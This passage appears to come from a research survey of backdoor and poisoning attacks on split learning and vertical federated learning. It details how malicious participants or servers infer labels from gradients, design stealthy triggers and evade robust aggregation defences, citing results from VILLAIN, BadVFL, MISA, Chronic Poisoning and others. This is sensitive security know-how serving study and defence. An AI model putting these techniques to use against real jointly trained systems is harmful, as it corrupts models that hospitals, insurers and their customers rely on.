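A server with layers of its own mixes these entries, so the sign no longer gives the label away. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Villain*, therefore use the size of the gradient. Their attack, VILLAIN, was one of the first backdoor attacks on vertical split learning. The attacker starts with one sample that it knows belongs to the target class. Call the embedding of this sample $e_t$. For a sample $i$ with an unknown label, the attacker first sends the true embedding and receives the gradient $g_i$. The next time the sample comes up, the attacker sends $e_t$ in its place and receives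 $\hat{g}_i$. It assigns the sample to the target class if

$$\frac{\|\hat{g}_i\|_2}{\|g_i\|_2} \le \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \|g_i\|_2 \le \mu .$$

A large gradient usually means a large error. Replacing customer $i$'s embedding with that of a customer who repaid keeps the error small if customer $i$ also repaid, because the new embedding fits the label. If customer $i$ defaulted, the replacement pushes the prediction toward the wrong label and the gradient grows. For example, with $\theta = 2$, a customer whose gradient goes from 0.10 to 0.12 passes the test, while one whose gradient goes from 0.10 to 0.90 fails. The second condition restricts the test to samples the model already predicts well.

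The attacker skips the first few epochs, when gradients are unstable. It trains a small classifier on the results so far to pick the most promising candidates in each batch. It draws each substitute at random from the samples it has already assigned to the target class, so that the server does not keep receiving the same vector.

Bai and colleagues tested this on four image datasets and two datasets of financial records. On CIFAR-10, 96.08% of the samples that the attacker assigned to the target class belonged there. An earlier method, which trains a classifier on the attacker's embeddings, reached 68.12%, or 76.35% in a version that also interferes with training.

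The poisoning rate of 1% understates how much the swapping disturbs training, because it counts only embeddings with a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attacker selected 14 of the 128 samples in each batch (11%) for swapping. Label inference alone lowered accuracy from 79.26% to 78.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.07% to 59.35% on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. On the other four datasets, accuracy rose or hardly changed.

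Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, compare the direction of the gradients. Their attacker also knows one sample of the target class, and substitutes its raw features for those of five samples in each batch. If the server has a single linear layer, with weights $W_c$ for class $c$, the gradient for the combined embedding is

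$$\sum_k p_k W_k - W_y .$$

The last term depends on the correct label, so gradients for samples from the same class tend to point the same way. The direction of a gradient can therefore carry information about the label, at least with a linear server, although Bai and colleagues argue that only its size does.

A server can add noise to the gradients to hide the labels, but the model learns from the same gradients. In Bai and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, noise that cut label inference accuracy to 20.94% also cut the model's accuracy to 26.47%. Lee and colleagues' attack doesn't use gradients. Several colluding participants share their features, each trains a model to recognize the target class, and they vote on which samples to poison. The attackers still need some labelled samples. Lee and colleagues report a success rate 30% higher than that of two gradient-based attacks.

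### The trigger

Once the attacker has found enough samples of the target class, it adds a fixed pattern $E$ to some of their embeddings:

$$\hat{e} = f(x) + E, \qquad E = M \otimes (\beta \cdot \Delta).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true embedding and $\otimes$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask $M$ is 1 at each coordinate the trigger changes and 0 elsewhere. The attacker picks the coordinates that vary most from sample to sample, since a change there is harder to notice. The pattern $\Delta = (+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta, \dots)$ alternates between two positive and two negative values, where $\delta$ is the average standard deviation of the chosen coordinates. $\beta$ sets the trigger's strength, and Bai and colleagues normally used 0.4.

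Suppose the embedding has six numbers, the mask selects the first four, and $\delta$ is 0.5. The trigger then changes each selected number by $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$:

$$(1.3,\, -0.4,\, 0.8,\, 2.1,\, 0.3,\, -0.6) \;\to\; (1.5,\, -0.2,\, 0.6,\, 1.9,\, 0.3,\, -0.6).$$

The trigger moves each selected coordinate by less than half a standard deviation, well within its normal variation. The server's model can still learn to recognize the trigger because it receives all the changes together. If the $m$ selected coordinates vary independently, the trigger shifts the embedding along its own pattern by $\beta\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations. That is 0.8 for four coordinates, 1.6 for 16 and 3.2 for 64. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that, with embeddings of 64 coordinates, the trigger had to cover at least 16 of them to work well on every dataset.

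During training, the attacker randomly leaves out some of the trigger's coordinates and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.2, so that the model doesn't depend on one exact pattern. In the example, the changes of 0.2 would range from 0.12 to 0.24. When the attacker later uses the backdoor, it sends the full trigger.

The attacker also changes the learning rate of its own layers, which sets how far each training step moves their weights. It raises the rate before the poisoning begins, so that the server's model relies more on the attacker's embeddings, then lowers it for the attack. The server may assign a learning rate, but it can't easily check whether a participant uses it.

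### How well VILLAIN works

With two participants and 1% poisoning, VILLAIN reached an attack success rate of 98.68% on CIFAR-10. At that rate, the attacker poisons 500 of the 50,000 training images, or a tenth of the target class. Clean accuracy fell from 78.29% without the attack to 76.87% with it. Bai and colleagues report a drop of less than one point, which is true of most of their datasets but not CIFAR-10.

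The attack weakened as the number of participants grew. The table shows its success rate when the participants divided each image equally and one of them was malicious. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Participants | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.68% | 92.79% | 99.55% |
| 4 | 100% | 98.57% | 80.64% | 84.98% |
| 8 | 94.86% | 65.59% | 62.19% | 59.12% |
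| 16 | 87.16% | 23.57% | 36.89% | 37.32% |

With 16 participants, the attacker supplies only a sixteenth of the server's input and sees only a sixteenth of each image. The smaller view makes labels harder to infer, and on CIFAR-10 the share of correct inferences fell from 96.08% to 65.39%. Both the smaller input and the less accurate inference probably weakened the attack. Bai and colleagues expect most real systems to consist of a few large companies, so the upper rows of the table matter more in practice.

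In the main experiments, the server combined embeddings by placing them end to end. Bai and colleagues also tried taking the sum, mean, maximum or minimum of the corresponding numbers. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate ranged from 82.98% with the minimum to 98.68% with end-to-end placement. The lowest rate on any dataset was 70.68%, with the mean on a set of bank marketing records.

The architecture mattered little in these tests. Success stayed above 90% when the server's model had between three and seven fully connected layers. For the participants' layers, Bai and colleagues used fully connected networks of four to eight layers on MNIST and the financial data, and a small convolutional network, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet on the other images. Success was above 92% with all of them. Because the attacker knows its own layers, only the tests of the server's model show whether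 the attack works without knowledge of the architecture, and those tests varied only the depth of a simple, fully connected network. Bai and colleagues expect that the attack may not work in split learning with graph neural networks, where participants and the server interact differently.

They also compared their additive trigger with a replacement trigger, which overwrites part of the embedding with the fixed values 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, using the same label inference for both. On CIFAR-10, the replacement trigger succeeded 23.66% of the time and the additive trigger 98.68%. On ImageNette the rates were 32.39% and 92.79%, and on MNIST both exceeded 96%. However, the replacement trigger covered only five numbers and the attacker did not randomize it during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding instead of overwriting. A longer, randomized replacement trigger might have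 done much better.

### Triggers in the raw features

An attacker can also put the trigger in its raw data and let its own layers carry it into the embedding. Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023), in *BadVFL*, took this route. (Xuan and colleagues gave their attack the same name.)

The BadVFL attacker needs more labelled data than VILLAIN's and used an auxiliary set of 40 images for CIFAR-10. The attacker runs these images through its own layers and trains a surrogate model of the server's classifier on the resulting embeddings. It uses the surrogate to label the rest of the training data and to find the part of an image where a change would affect the loss most, then places a 5 × 5 pixel trigger there.

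The next step resembles feature collision. The attacker picks a source class, whose images it wants the model to misclassify, and a target class. It adds the trigger to copies of source images, then slightly alters some target images so that their embeddings move towards those of the triggered copies. The server's model learns to give the target label to both the altered images and the triggered copies.

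The attacker has to divide the training rounds between inferring labels and poisoning. In a 100-round run on CIFAR-10, switching from inference to poisoning after round 60 gave a success rate of 85%. Switching after round 10 gave only 35%, because the inferred labels were still poor, and switching after round 90 gave 37%, because too few rounds were left for poisoning.

BadVFL's 85% success rate came with a poisoning budget of 10%, and a budget of 1% gave 61%. These budgets aren't directly comparable with VILLAIN's 1%, because Naseri and colleagues describe poisoning a share of the target class, whereas Bai and colleagues count poisoned embeddings as a share of everything the attacker sends. On CIFAR-10, 10% of one class and 1% of the whole dataset are both 500 images. With that many poisoned, BadVFL succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 98.68% for VILLAIN, and BadVFL reduced the model's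 accuracy from 81% to 77%. The two studies also used different networks, and Naseri and colleagues measured success on only one pair of classes, airplanes and automobiles.

BadVFL seems to have remained more effective with many participants. With ten participants and one attacker, it still succeeded 77.1% of the time on CIFAR-10. But Naseri and colleagues doubled the poisoning budget to 20% and let the attacker choose the two classes with the most similar embeddings, which makes the attack easier.

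Xuan and colleagues took a simpler approach. Their attacker finds samples of the target class, replaces their features with those of random other samples in the batch, and adds a white square. The attacker's half of the image then contains no other useful information about the class, so the square is the only part of that half the model can connect with the label. The attack reached 94.98% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned.

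As with saved features, writing directly to the embedding gives an attacker more freedom than altering raw data. But someone with no control over a participant's computers could still use a trigger in the raw features. For instance, if the trigger were a certain pattern of insurance claims, a customer could activate the backdoor by filing those claims.

### An attack without a trigger

Liu and colleagues asked whether a participant needs to poison the training at all. Their attacker follows the protocol throughout and only records its own embeddings from the last epoch. It knows one labelled sample from each class, which it uses to sort the recorded embeddings into classes. It then calculates the centre $\bar{e}_t$ of the target class. When the finished model is in use, the attacker sends

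$$\tilde{e} = \eta\,\bar{e}_t + \epsilon$$

in place of the true embedding. The random noise $\epsilon$ keeps the server from receiving the same vector every time. The factor $\eta$ amplifies the embedding so that it outweighs those of honest participants. Liu and colleagues recommend a value slightly above the ratio of honest to malicious participants, so slightly above 3 if one of four is malicious. Above twice the ratio, success usually fell sharply.

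This is called a backdoor attack, but the attacker plants nothing and the training data stays clean. It is closer to an adversarial example, except that the attacker can set part of the server's input to any value. An attacker that sends embeddings with every prediction has much less reason to poison, because it may get the result it wants without taking any risk during training.

With two participants, the triggerless attack succeeded 100% of the time on all five datasets. With four, it succeeded 85.08% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 88.54% on CINIC-10, and with 32 it still succeeded 54.25% of the time on CINIC-10. The 100% on Criteo, a set of advertising records, is probably weak evidence that the attack works, because every attack scored almost 100% there, even with three participants. Under every attack, the model had an accuracy of about 77.5% and correctly classified more than 99% of the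 target class, which would happen if it assigned nearly everything to one large class.

The attack did not depend on sorting the embeddings correctly. On CIFAR-10, the attacker inferred only about a fifth of the labels correctly. The centre of a badly sorted group can still lean towards the target class, and amplification makes it lean further.

Amplification also makes the attack easier to detect. Liu and colleagues had the server record the largest embedding that each participant sent during training and replace anything larger. With four participants, this cut the attack's success rate to 0.08% on MNIST and 36.47% on CIFAR-10, but on CINIC-10 it remained at 62.78%.

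Their experiments also support VILLAIN's use of the learning rate. With four participants and a learning rate of 0.01 for the honest ones, raising the attacker's rate from 0.01 to 1 increased the success of the triggerless attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.55% to 97.96%. However, an attacker that raises its learning rate this way no longer follows the protocol.

In the same tests with four participants, VILLAIN succeeded only 7.85% of the time on CIFAR-10, where Bai and colleagues had measured 98.57%. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to poor label inference, which was right for only about 21% of samples, compared with 91.17% in the original experiments. All the attacks had nearly the same inference accuracy, so they may have shared one inference method in place of VILLAIN's own. Poor inference cannot be the whole explanation, because it was just as poor with two participants and VILLAIN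 still succeeded 99.35% of the time.

### The challenge from BVBench

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), who are not the Zhao and colleagues who surveyed data poisoning, question this whole line of research in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*. They examined nine attacks, including VILLAIN and both attacks named BadVFL, and listed what each attacker has to know. Every attack requires some knowledge of the task, such as a labelled sample of the target class, labelled samples of every class, or the predictions of the finished model.

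Zhao and colleagues argue that a participant would have none of this. The party with the labels does not have to explain the task, so the others may not know what the classes mean or even how many there are. They therefore define a practical threat model in which the attacker can send any embeddings it likes but knows nothing about the task. They conclude that none of the nine attacks is feasible under this model.

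They then gave the attacker the required knowledge and tested the attacks on a benchmark they call BVBench. Earlier studies mostly cut ordinary images into pieces, which is not how data is divided between organizations. BVBench adds five datasets with more natural divisions, covering satellite images, human movement (KUHAR), heart recordings (PTB-XL), vehicles, and web images with tags (NUSWIDE).

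The benchmark's measures give small classes the same weight as large ones. For $C$ classes, a target class $t$ and the test samples $D_c$ of each class $c$, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{prediction for triggered } x = t\big].$$

The sum includes samples that already belong to the target class, so even a trigger that doesn't change the model's predictions scores above zero. Zhao and colleagues report averages over the possible target classes. With such a trigger, each prediction counts as a success for exactly one target, so the average is about $1/C$. The table compares this baseline with the results for three attacks. The third, BackSplitVFL, adds a trigger to embeddings and needs several labelled samples of the target class.

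| Dataset | Participants | Classes | Useless trigger | VILLAIN | BadVFL (Naseri) | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 10% | 9.99% | 15.49% | 88.04% |
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 25% | 15.10% | 7.92% | 100% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 5.6% | 0.04% | 5.31% | 72.11% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 20% | 26.34% | 20.38% | 98.84% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 40.87% | 36.64% | 87.61% |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 2 | 50% | 55.27% | 49.86% | 82.04% |

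VILLAIN and BadVFL did at best slightly better than a useless trigger, and sometimes did worse. VILLAIN also damaged the model on some datasets. On KUHAR, the F-score averaged over the classes fell from 62.93% to 12.43%, which an owner would notice at once.

BackSplitVFL, however, succeeded at least 72% of the time on every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that no attack is consistently strong. It did reduce accuracy on some datasets, and on the satellite data the average F-score fell from 66.76% to 57.24%. LMP, which also works on embeddings and needs several labelled samples, reached 92.04% on CIFAR-10 and more than 96% on the vehicle data and NUSWIDE. The benchmark gives good reason to doubt some published success rates, but also shows that an attacker with a few labels can do serious harm on realistic data.

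The BVBench results also contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who tested the same three attacks. On CIFAR-10 with two participants, they measured success rates of 99.35% for VILLAIN, 100% for BadVFL and 15.84% for BackSplitVFL, which they call BASL. In BVBench, VILLAIN and BadVFL nearly always failed, while BackSplitVFL nearly always worked.

Differences in settings could explain much of this. BVBench trains every system for 50 epochs with the Adam optimizer and the same learning rate, and its CIFAR-10 embeddings have 512 numbers. Bai and colleagues used embeddings of 64 numbers and, according to Zhao and colleagues, a simpler optimizer with a higher learning rate. BVBench mostly keeps each attack's original settings and uses the ones chosen for CIFAR-10 on all the other datasets. This makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker could adjust the trigger and thresholds to each system.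 VILLAIN's 9.99% therefore suggests that the attack is fragile, but it doesn't establish a limit on what the attack can achieve.

Other results point to the same fragility. On the satellite data, almost every attack worked best when the target was the largest class. One attack's success rate on the vehicle data fell from 100% to zero between two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later, so a study that measured it only once could have reported either figure. For LFBA, another of the nine attacks, a 20% reduction in label quality could lower success on the vehicle data by more than 25%, and on the satellite data the attack failed even with perfect labels.

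Triggers in embeddings worked better than triggers in raw features on the satellite data, with both two and 16 participants. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attacker's own layers weaken a raw trigger before it reaches the server. But successful attacks produced embeddings with unusually large values, which a simple measure could separate almost perfectly from normal ones.

### Whether a participant would know the task

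The claim that no attack is feasible depends on the threat model's assumption that participants know nothing about the task. Liu and colleagues assume the opposite, arguing that participants work towards a common objective and typically share a few training examples beforehand, so an attacker could easily have some labels. Neither group supports its view with evidence from contracts or working systems.

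In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare center supply data to an insurance company. They seem unlikely to be completely ignorant of what the model is for, since they would know that they were dealing with an insurer. In the same paper, the parties negotiate payment, network architectures and their role in later predictions before training starts, which would be hard to do without learning something about the purpose. The law may also limit secrecy, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires organizations to specify the purpose for which they process personal data.

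The attacks also differ greatly in how much the attacker needs to know. VILLAIN needs one sample of the target class. An employee of the wearable company who has bought a policy from the insurer might know their own outcome, which could be enough. The triggerless attack needs a sample of every class, which is easy with two classes and much harder with 18. BackSplitVFL and LMP, which did well in the benchmark, need several samples of the target class.

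Labels are easier to keep secret in some tasks. People whom a company has flagged for suspected fraud usually don't know it, and neither would a participant that supplied data about them. Zhao and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for such tasks. It is less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe, because a single leaked label could invalidate it.

Zhao and colleagues outline how an attacker could proceed without any labels, and they do not claim that ignorance of the task makes these systems secure. The attacker would group training samples that seem to belong to the same class, give each group its own trigger, and plant all the triggers at once. After training, it would send embeddings containing each trigger to see which class each one produces. This last step works only if the attacker can see some outcomes, such as whether the insurer accepts a customer. An attacker who can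 see outcomes could also collect labelled samples and use an existing attack the next time the owner retrained the model.

The main difficulty is grouping examples by class. In tests, gradients separated the classes only early in training, while embeddings did so only after the attacker's layers had learned useful features. The triggers can also interfere with one another. When BackSplitVFL targeted all four classes of the satellite data at once, it succeeded every time for the largest class and never for the other three.

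## Other attacks on split learning: clients with labels and hostile servers

An attacker in vertical split learning, such as the one in VILLAIN, has to infer labels it never sees. In split federated learning, each client holds complete examples with their labels. For example, several hospitals might train one model, each using scans of its own patients. Every client runs an identical copy of the network's first layers, and a server runs the rest.

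In each round, the clients send their cut-layer activations and labels to the server, which returns activation gradients, as usual in split learning. The server combines the weight gradients from all the clients to update its own layers. Each client then updates its copy of the first layers and uploads it to a second server, which merges the copies and sends the result back for the next round.

A malicious client can falsify the labels, the activations or the weights it uploads. *TOFD* (2026) and *HealSplit* (2025), which both propose defences, assume that a client can also alter inputs and combine all four attacks.

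### Poisoning the weights that clients hold

In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only the uploaded weights. They expected split federated learning to resist poisoning better than ordinary federated learning, because each client holds fewer weights and so has less room to hide harmful changes.

In their tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and knew the honest clients' updates. The attacker averages those updates and shifts every number in the average by a multiple of its standard deviation, choosing the largest multiple that still gets past the server's defence. The defences were the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values for each weight and averages the rest. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the trimmed mean. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters.

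| Network and data | Early cut | Middle cut | Late cut | Ordinary federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 | 47 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 | 49.3 |
| Small network, FEMNIST | 0 | 2.3 | 8 | 18 |

According to the abstract, the damage is one fifth of that in federated learning. This is about right for AlexNet with an early cut, but for VGG11 the same cut reduced the damage only to about a third, and a late cut hardly reduced it. The protection comes from giving clients very few layers, and splitting the network alone does little.

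Khan and colleagues left the poisoning of activations to future work.

### MISA

No client can edit the server's layers, but those layers are trained on the activations that clients send. In *MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023), malicious clients use false activations to corrupt the server's layers and false weights to damage the clients' layers.

For an activation $x$ with label $y$, a malicious client sends

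$$\hat{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{x} - 1.5\,\delta, \qquad \lambda = 0.05,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\delta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the attackers' own activations with that label. The formula applies to each coordinate separately. If a coordinate has the value 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the client sends

$$0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 2 - 1.5 \times 1 = 0.55.$$

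A value of 1 would become 0.45, and two values that were 2 apart would be 0.1 apart, so the message contains almost no information about the individual image. It still identifies the class, because the mean and standard deviation belong to that class. The small contribution of $x$ keeps the vectors from being identical, since identical vectors would reveal the attack.

Wan and colleagues took the factor 1.5 from earlier attacks on federated learning and consider it small enough to evade detection. A server that checked one coordinate at a time could plausibly miss the shift, since honest values often lie 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. However, MISA shifts every coordinate downwards. Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates that vary independently, and the server averages their deviations from the class mean, measured in standard deviations. The average would nearly always be between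 −0.1 and 0.1 for an honest vector and about −1.5 for a poisoned one. Real activations are correlated, so honest averages would vary more and poisoned vectors would be harder to distinguish, but a server that examined whole vectors might still notice the shift.

The formula can also produce impossible values. If the cut comes directly after a ReLU, unaltered activations are never negative, but the formula turns a value of 1 into −0.5 when the mean and standard deviation are both 1.

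For the clients' layers, the attacker starts from the average of the honest clients' weights and moves as far from it as possible without becoming an outlier. The sum of squared distances from the malicious weights to all the honest ones must not exceed the largest such sum for any honest client. The attacker tries three directions, increasingly favouring those that have shifted the merged model most, and searches for the largest step within this limit. Wan and colleagues stress that the attacker doesn't know the server's defence, but their formula uses the honest clients' weights and they don't explain how the attacker would get them. The attacker might estimate them by first training its own clients honestly.

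They tested MISA on CIFAR-10 with 20 malicious clients out of 100. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points under three defences.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | MISA | Activations only | Clients' weights only | Wrong labels | Attack of Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 52.13% | 15.19 | 5.90 | 4.82 | 6.87 | 42.13 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.78% | 32.97 | 4.57 | 29.96 | 7.06 | 27.77 |
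| Median | 72.79% | 37.86 | 5.56 | 22.66 | 7.03 | 30.78 |

Falsifying activations alone did less harm than sending wrong labels, probably because the formula leaves the labels correct. The server only learns that some odd-looking vectors belong to the right class, and four fifths of its data is unpoisoned.

The false activations had a larger effect when combined with the other half of the attack. Under the median, the separate effects of the two halves add up to a loss of 28.22 points, but the combined attack caused a loss of 37.86. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to misalignment, meaning that the clients' layers and the server's layers no longer fit each other. The combined attack also did more damage than the sum of its halves under Krum, but slightly less under the trimmed mean, so misalignment does not always add to the damage.

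Under Krum, Khan and colleagues' attack was much more destructive and reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Unlike MISA, it has to be designed for the particular defence, so the attacker must know which one the server uses. All three defences compare the weights or weight gradients that result from each client's data, not the activations, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the false activations would pass a check on the activations themselves.

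### Following past gradients

MISA applies the same shift whatever the server's layers have learned. A client can also aim its changes using the activation gradients that the server returns. Wu, Yuan and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as Smash Poisoning, according to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The activation gradient $g$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An honest client adjusts its layers to move the activation the other way. An attacker can instead add a multiple of the gradient to the activation:

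$$a' = a + \varepsilon g, \qquad L(a') \approx L(a) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2^2 .$$

For a gradient of $(0.2, -0.1)$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the activation shifts by $(0.4, -0.2)$ and the loss rises by about 0.1. The client must send each activation before it receives the corresponding gradient, so the attack relies on gradients from earlier rounds. The client does not need to know the server's architecture, because the gradient reflects how the server's layers respond.

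Raising the loss on a training example does not necessarily make the model worse. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, altering the inputs but keeping the correct labels, to make a network more robust. This may be why the attack became much stronger, as Liu and colleagues report, when Wu, Yuan and colleagues added wrong labels.

Changing labels is also the simplest attack for a client that holds them. In *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (Zahir Ismail and Shukla, 2023), malicious clients changed only the labels on heartbeat recordings and handwritten digits. Choosing wrong labels at random did more damage than relabelling one class as another, and so did giving an example the label of the example least similar to it.

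Robustness also depends on how the server combines clients. In one variant of split federated learning, the server averages over all the clients before it updates its layers, while in another it updates them after each client in turn. Liu and colleagues describe tests by Gajbhiye and colleagues in which the second variant was markedly less robust to wrong labels, presumably because nothing dilutes a malicious client's contribution.

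A client with labels can also plant a backdoor as in BadNets, and SafeSplit defends against such clients. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) considered these client attacks feasible and studied a harder case in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, where the server attacks and all the clients are honest.

### Why a server finds it hard to poison its clients

A hostile server can change its own layers freely, but a backdoor trigger in an image must first pass through the clients' layers. The server never sees the images and can change the clients' weights only through the activation gradients it returns.

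Of the two factors in a weight gradient, the server controls only the gradient coming back. The incoming activation comes from clean images. Tajalli and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that has one unit per layer. If $a$ is the incoming activation for a clean image and $a'$ the one for a poisoned image, a server that wants the client's weight to change as if the image were poisoned must multiply its gradient by

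$$\frac{a'}{a}.$$

Both numbers are inside the client's part of the network, and the next layer down needs a different factor. The server therefore cannot reproduce ordinary poisoned training step by step, but some other series of gradients might still lead to a backdoor.

Tajalli and colleagues tried two methods. They assumed that the server receives the labels, knows the architecture of the clients' layers and has as much data as one client. In one method, the server trains a surrogate client on images of which half carry a trigger, and combines its loss with that of the honest client:

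$$L = \alpha L_{\text{honest}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{surrogate}} .$$

The problem with this design is that the surrogate's loss does not depend on the honest client's activations. If the server differentiates $L$ in the usual way, the honest client therefore receives only $\alpha$ times its normal gradient, and the backdoor can influence that gradient only by changing the server's layers.

In the other method, the server trains two complete networks on its own data, one clean and one with a backdoor. It then trains an autoencoder to translate clean activations into backdoored ones. During the real training, the server passes half of the clients' activations through the autoencoder before they enter its own layers.

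The translator left accuracy intact, but its attack success rate was mostly close to zero. The surrogate client's success rate exceeded 90% on MNIST in many settings with an early cut. Its best results were 78.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 78.7% on CIFAR-10, but most were far lower. These results came with a large trigger of 8 × 8 pixels, which favors the attack. With a 4 × 4 trigger, the best result even on MNIST was 30%.

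Tajalli and colleagues conclude that split learning is highly resistant to such attacks. They think MNIST was an exception because its images are so simple that the trigger survives a few clean layers and reaches the server's backdoored layers. A server may therefore not need to poison the clients if it can predict how their layers will transform a triggered image.

### Steering the clients towards a shadow model

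Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Poisoning*, reported much higher success rates. (They are not the Yu and colleagues who poisoned class scores.) Their server also receives the labels, but it needs only a small set of similar images and no information about the clients' layers. The attack has three stages.

In the first, the clients train normally. After each client's turn, the server freezes its own layers and trains a shadow model that imitates the clients' layers. It trains this model on its own images, some of which carry a trigger. Because the server's layers are frozen, the shadow model has to produce activations that those layers can already use. An extra classifier learns to tell triggered images from clean ones by their activations, which pushes the shadow model to produce different activations for the two.

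In the second stage, the server trains the shadow model and its own layers together, without the clients, until the backdoor works well.

In the third stage, the server freezes both and adds a discriminator $D$, a network that estimates how likely an activation is to come from the shadow model and not from a client. The server then returns gradients of

$$\log\big(1 - D(z_c)\big),$$

where $z_c$ is the client's activation. By lowering this loss, as it would any other, the client makes its activations resemble those of the shadow model. The server also returns the gradient for the ordinary task, to limit the loss of accuracy.

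On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 images on the server, 100 of them containing the trigger, the attack success rate was 91.8% and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 88.2%. On MNIST, with 500 images, the success rate was 92.8% and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.3%. Yu and colleagues call the effect on the main task limited, although the error rate on MNIST rose about sixfold.

It is unclear how much of this backdoor is in the clients' layers. Those layers never process a triggered image in training, and the early layers of an image classifier may just pass a white square along, as in the MNIST experiments of Tajalli and colleagues. One result favors Yu and colleagues' explanation that the clients learn from the shadow model. Giving the clients one more block of layers raised the success rate on all four datasets, whereas extra layers usually made the surrogate client less effective. But Yu and colleagues tested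 only two cut positions, both near the start of the network.

### Swapping activations inside the server

*IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) uses a simpler method. The server again freezes its own layers while it trains a "parrot model" to imitate the clients' layers. It then replaces one client activation in each batch of 32 with the parrot's activation for a triggered image, and changes the label to the target class. With a small patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 96.92% of the time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell only from 87.20% to 86.22%.

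This is similar to the surrogate client, and freezing probably explains much of the difference. A surrogate that trains alongside the server's layers can develop its own representation of images, and the server's layers then learn to recognize the trigger in a form that no real client produces.

Xi and colleagues also repeated the earlier attacks and got results that contradict the original papers. In their tests, *Chronic Poisoning* reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 38.74% with the patch trigger, where Yu and colleagues had reported 88.2%. The autoencoder reached a success rate of 92.42%, where Tajalli and colleagues had found almost none, but accuracy was 10.49%, which with ten classes suggests that the network gave nearly every image the same label. These discrepancies mean that the results depend heavily on implementation details, and no independent group seems to have settled which figures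 are typical.

If the server doesn't know how many layers the clients have, it trains parrots of increasing depth until the loss stops falling. A parrot with too few layers can ruin the attack. Against clients with three convolutional layers, the patch trigger succeeded 14.13% of the time with a one-layer parrot and 94.33% of the time with a two-layer parrot. A subtler trigger that slightly warps the image succeeded only 2.5% of the time with two layers.

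### A backdoor added after training

*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) attacks a version of split learning designed to protect labels. The client keeps the first and last layers and computes the loss itself. The server holds only the middle layers and sees neither images nor labels.

Their server follows the protocol throughout training and only records the activations it receives. It uses these activations to work out how to edit its own weights after training. This is not poisoning of intermediate training data in the strict sense, because no message is false.

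The server first trains a surrogate of the client's first layers, using a discriminator to make the surrogate resemble the client. The client therefore receives no manipulated gradients, unlike in *Chronic Poisoning*, where the discriminator makes the client resemble the server's model. The server then runs images with and without the trigger through the surrogate and finds the 50 output coordinates that the trigger changes most. It uses their average values for the triggered images as the trigger embedding.

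The server has no labels, so it groups the outputs of its own layers into as many clusters as there are classes and finds the cluster closest to its own images of the target class. It then trains its layers to map the trigger embedding to the centre of that cluster while keeping their outputs for recorded activations unchanged.

Across three networks and three datasets, the attack succeeded between 75.4% and 100% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 1.18 points. The surrogate was far from a perfect substitute for the client's first layers, and using it in their place in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 81.30% to 55.48%. When the server did not know the client's architecture and used a surrogate of a different design, success on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 fell from around 75% to around 70%, and the backdoor lowered accuracy by up to 3 points.

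The table compares the server-side attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Server receives labels | What the server changes | Server's own images | Knowledge of the clients' layers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate client (Tajalli and colleagues) | Yes | Loss | 6,250 to 25,000 | Architecture | 78.7% at best, usually much lower |
| Autoencoder (Tajalli and colleagues) | Yes | Activations it receives | 6,250 to 25,000 | Architecture | Near zero |
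| *Chronic Poisoning* | Yes | Gradients it returns | 2,500 | None | 91.8% |
| *IBAS* | Yes | Activations and labels it receives | 10,000 | None, infers depth | 96.92% with a patch |
| *Dullahan* | No | Its own weights, after training | 5,000 | Architecture, or none | 75.4% to 81.4% with known architecture |

All the attacks need images similar to the clients' own. The experiments took these images from the same datasets as the clients' images, which is the most favorable case for the attacker. A server that helps hospitals train on rare scans might have no such images.

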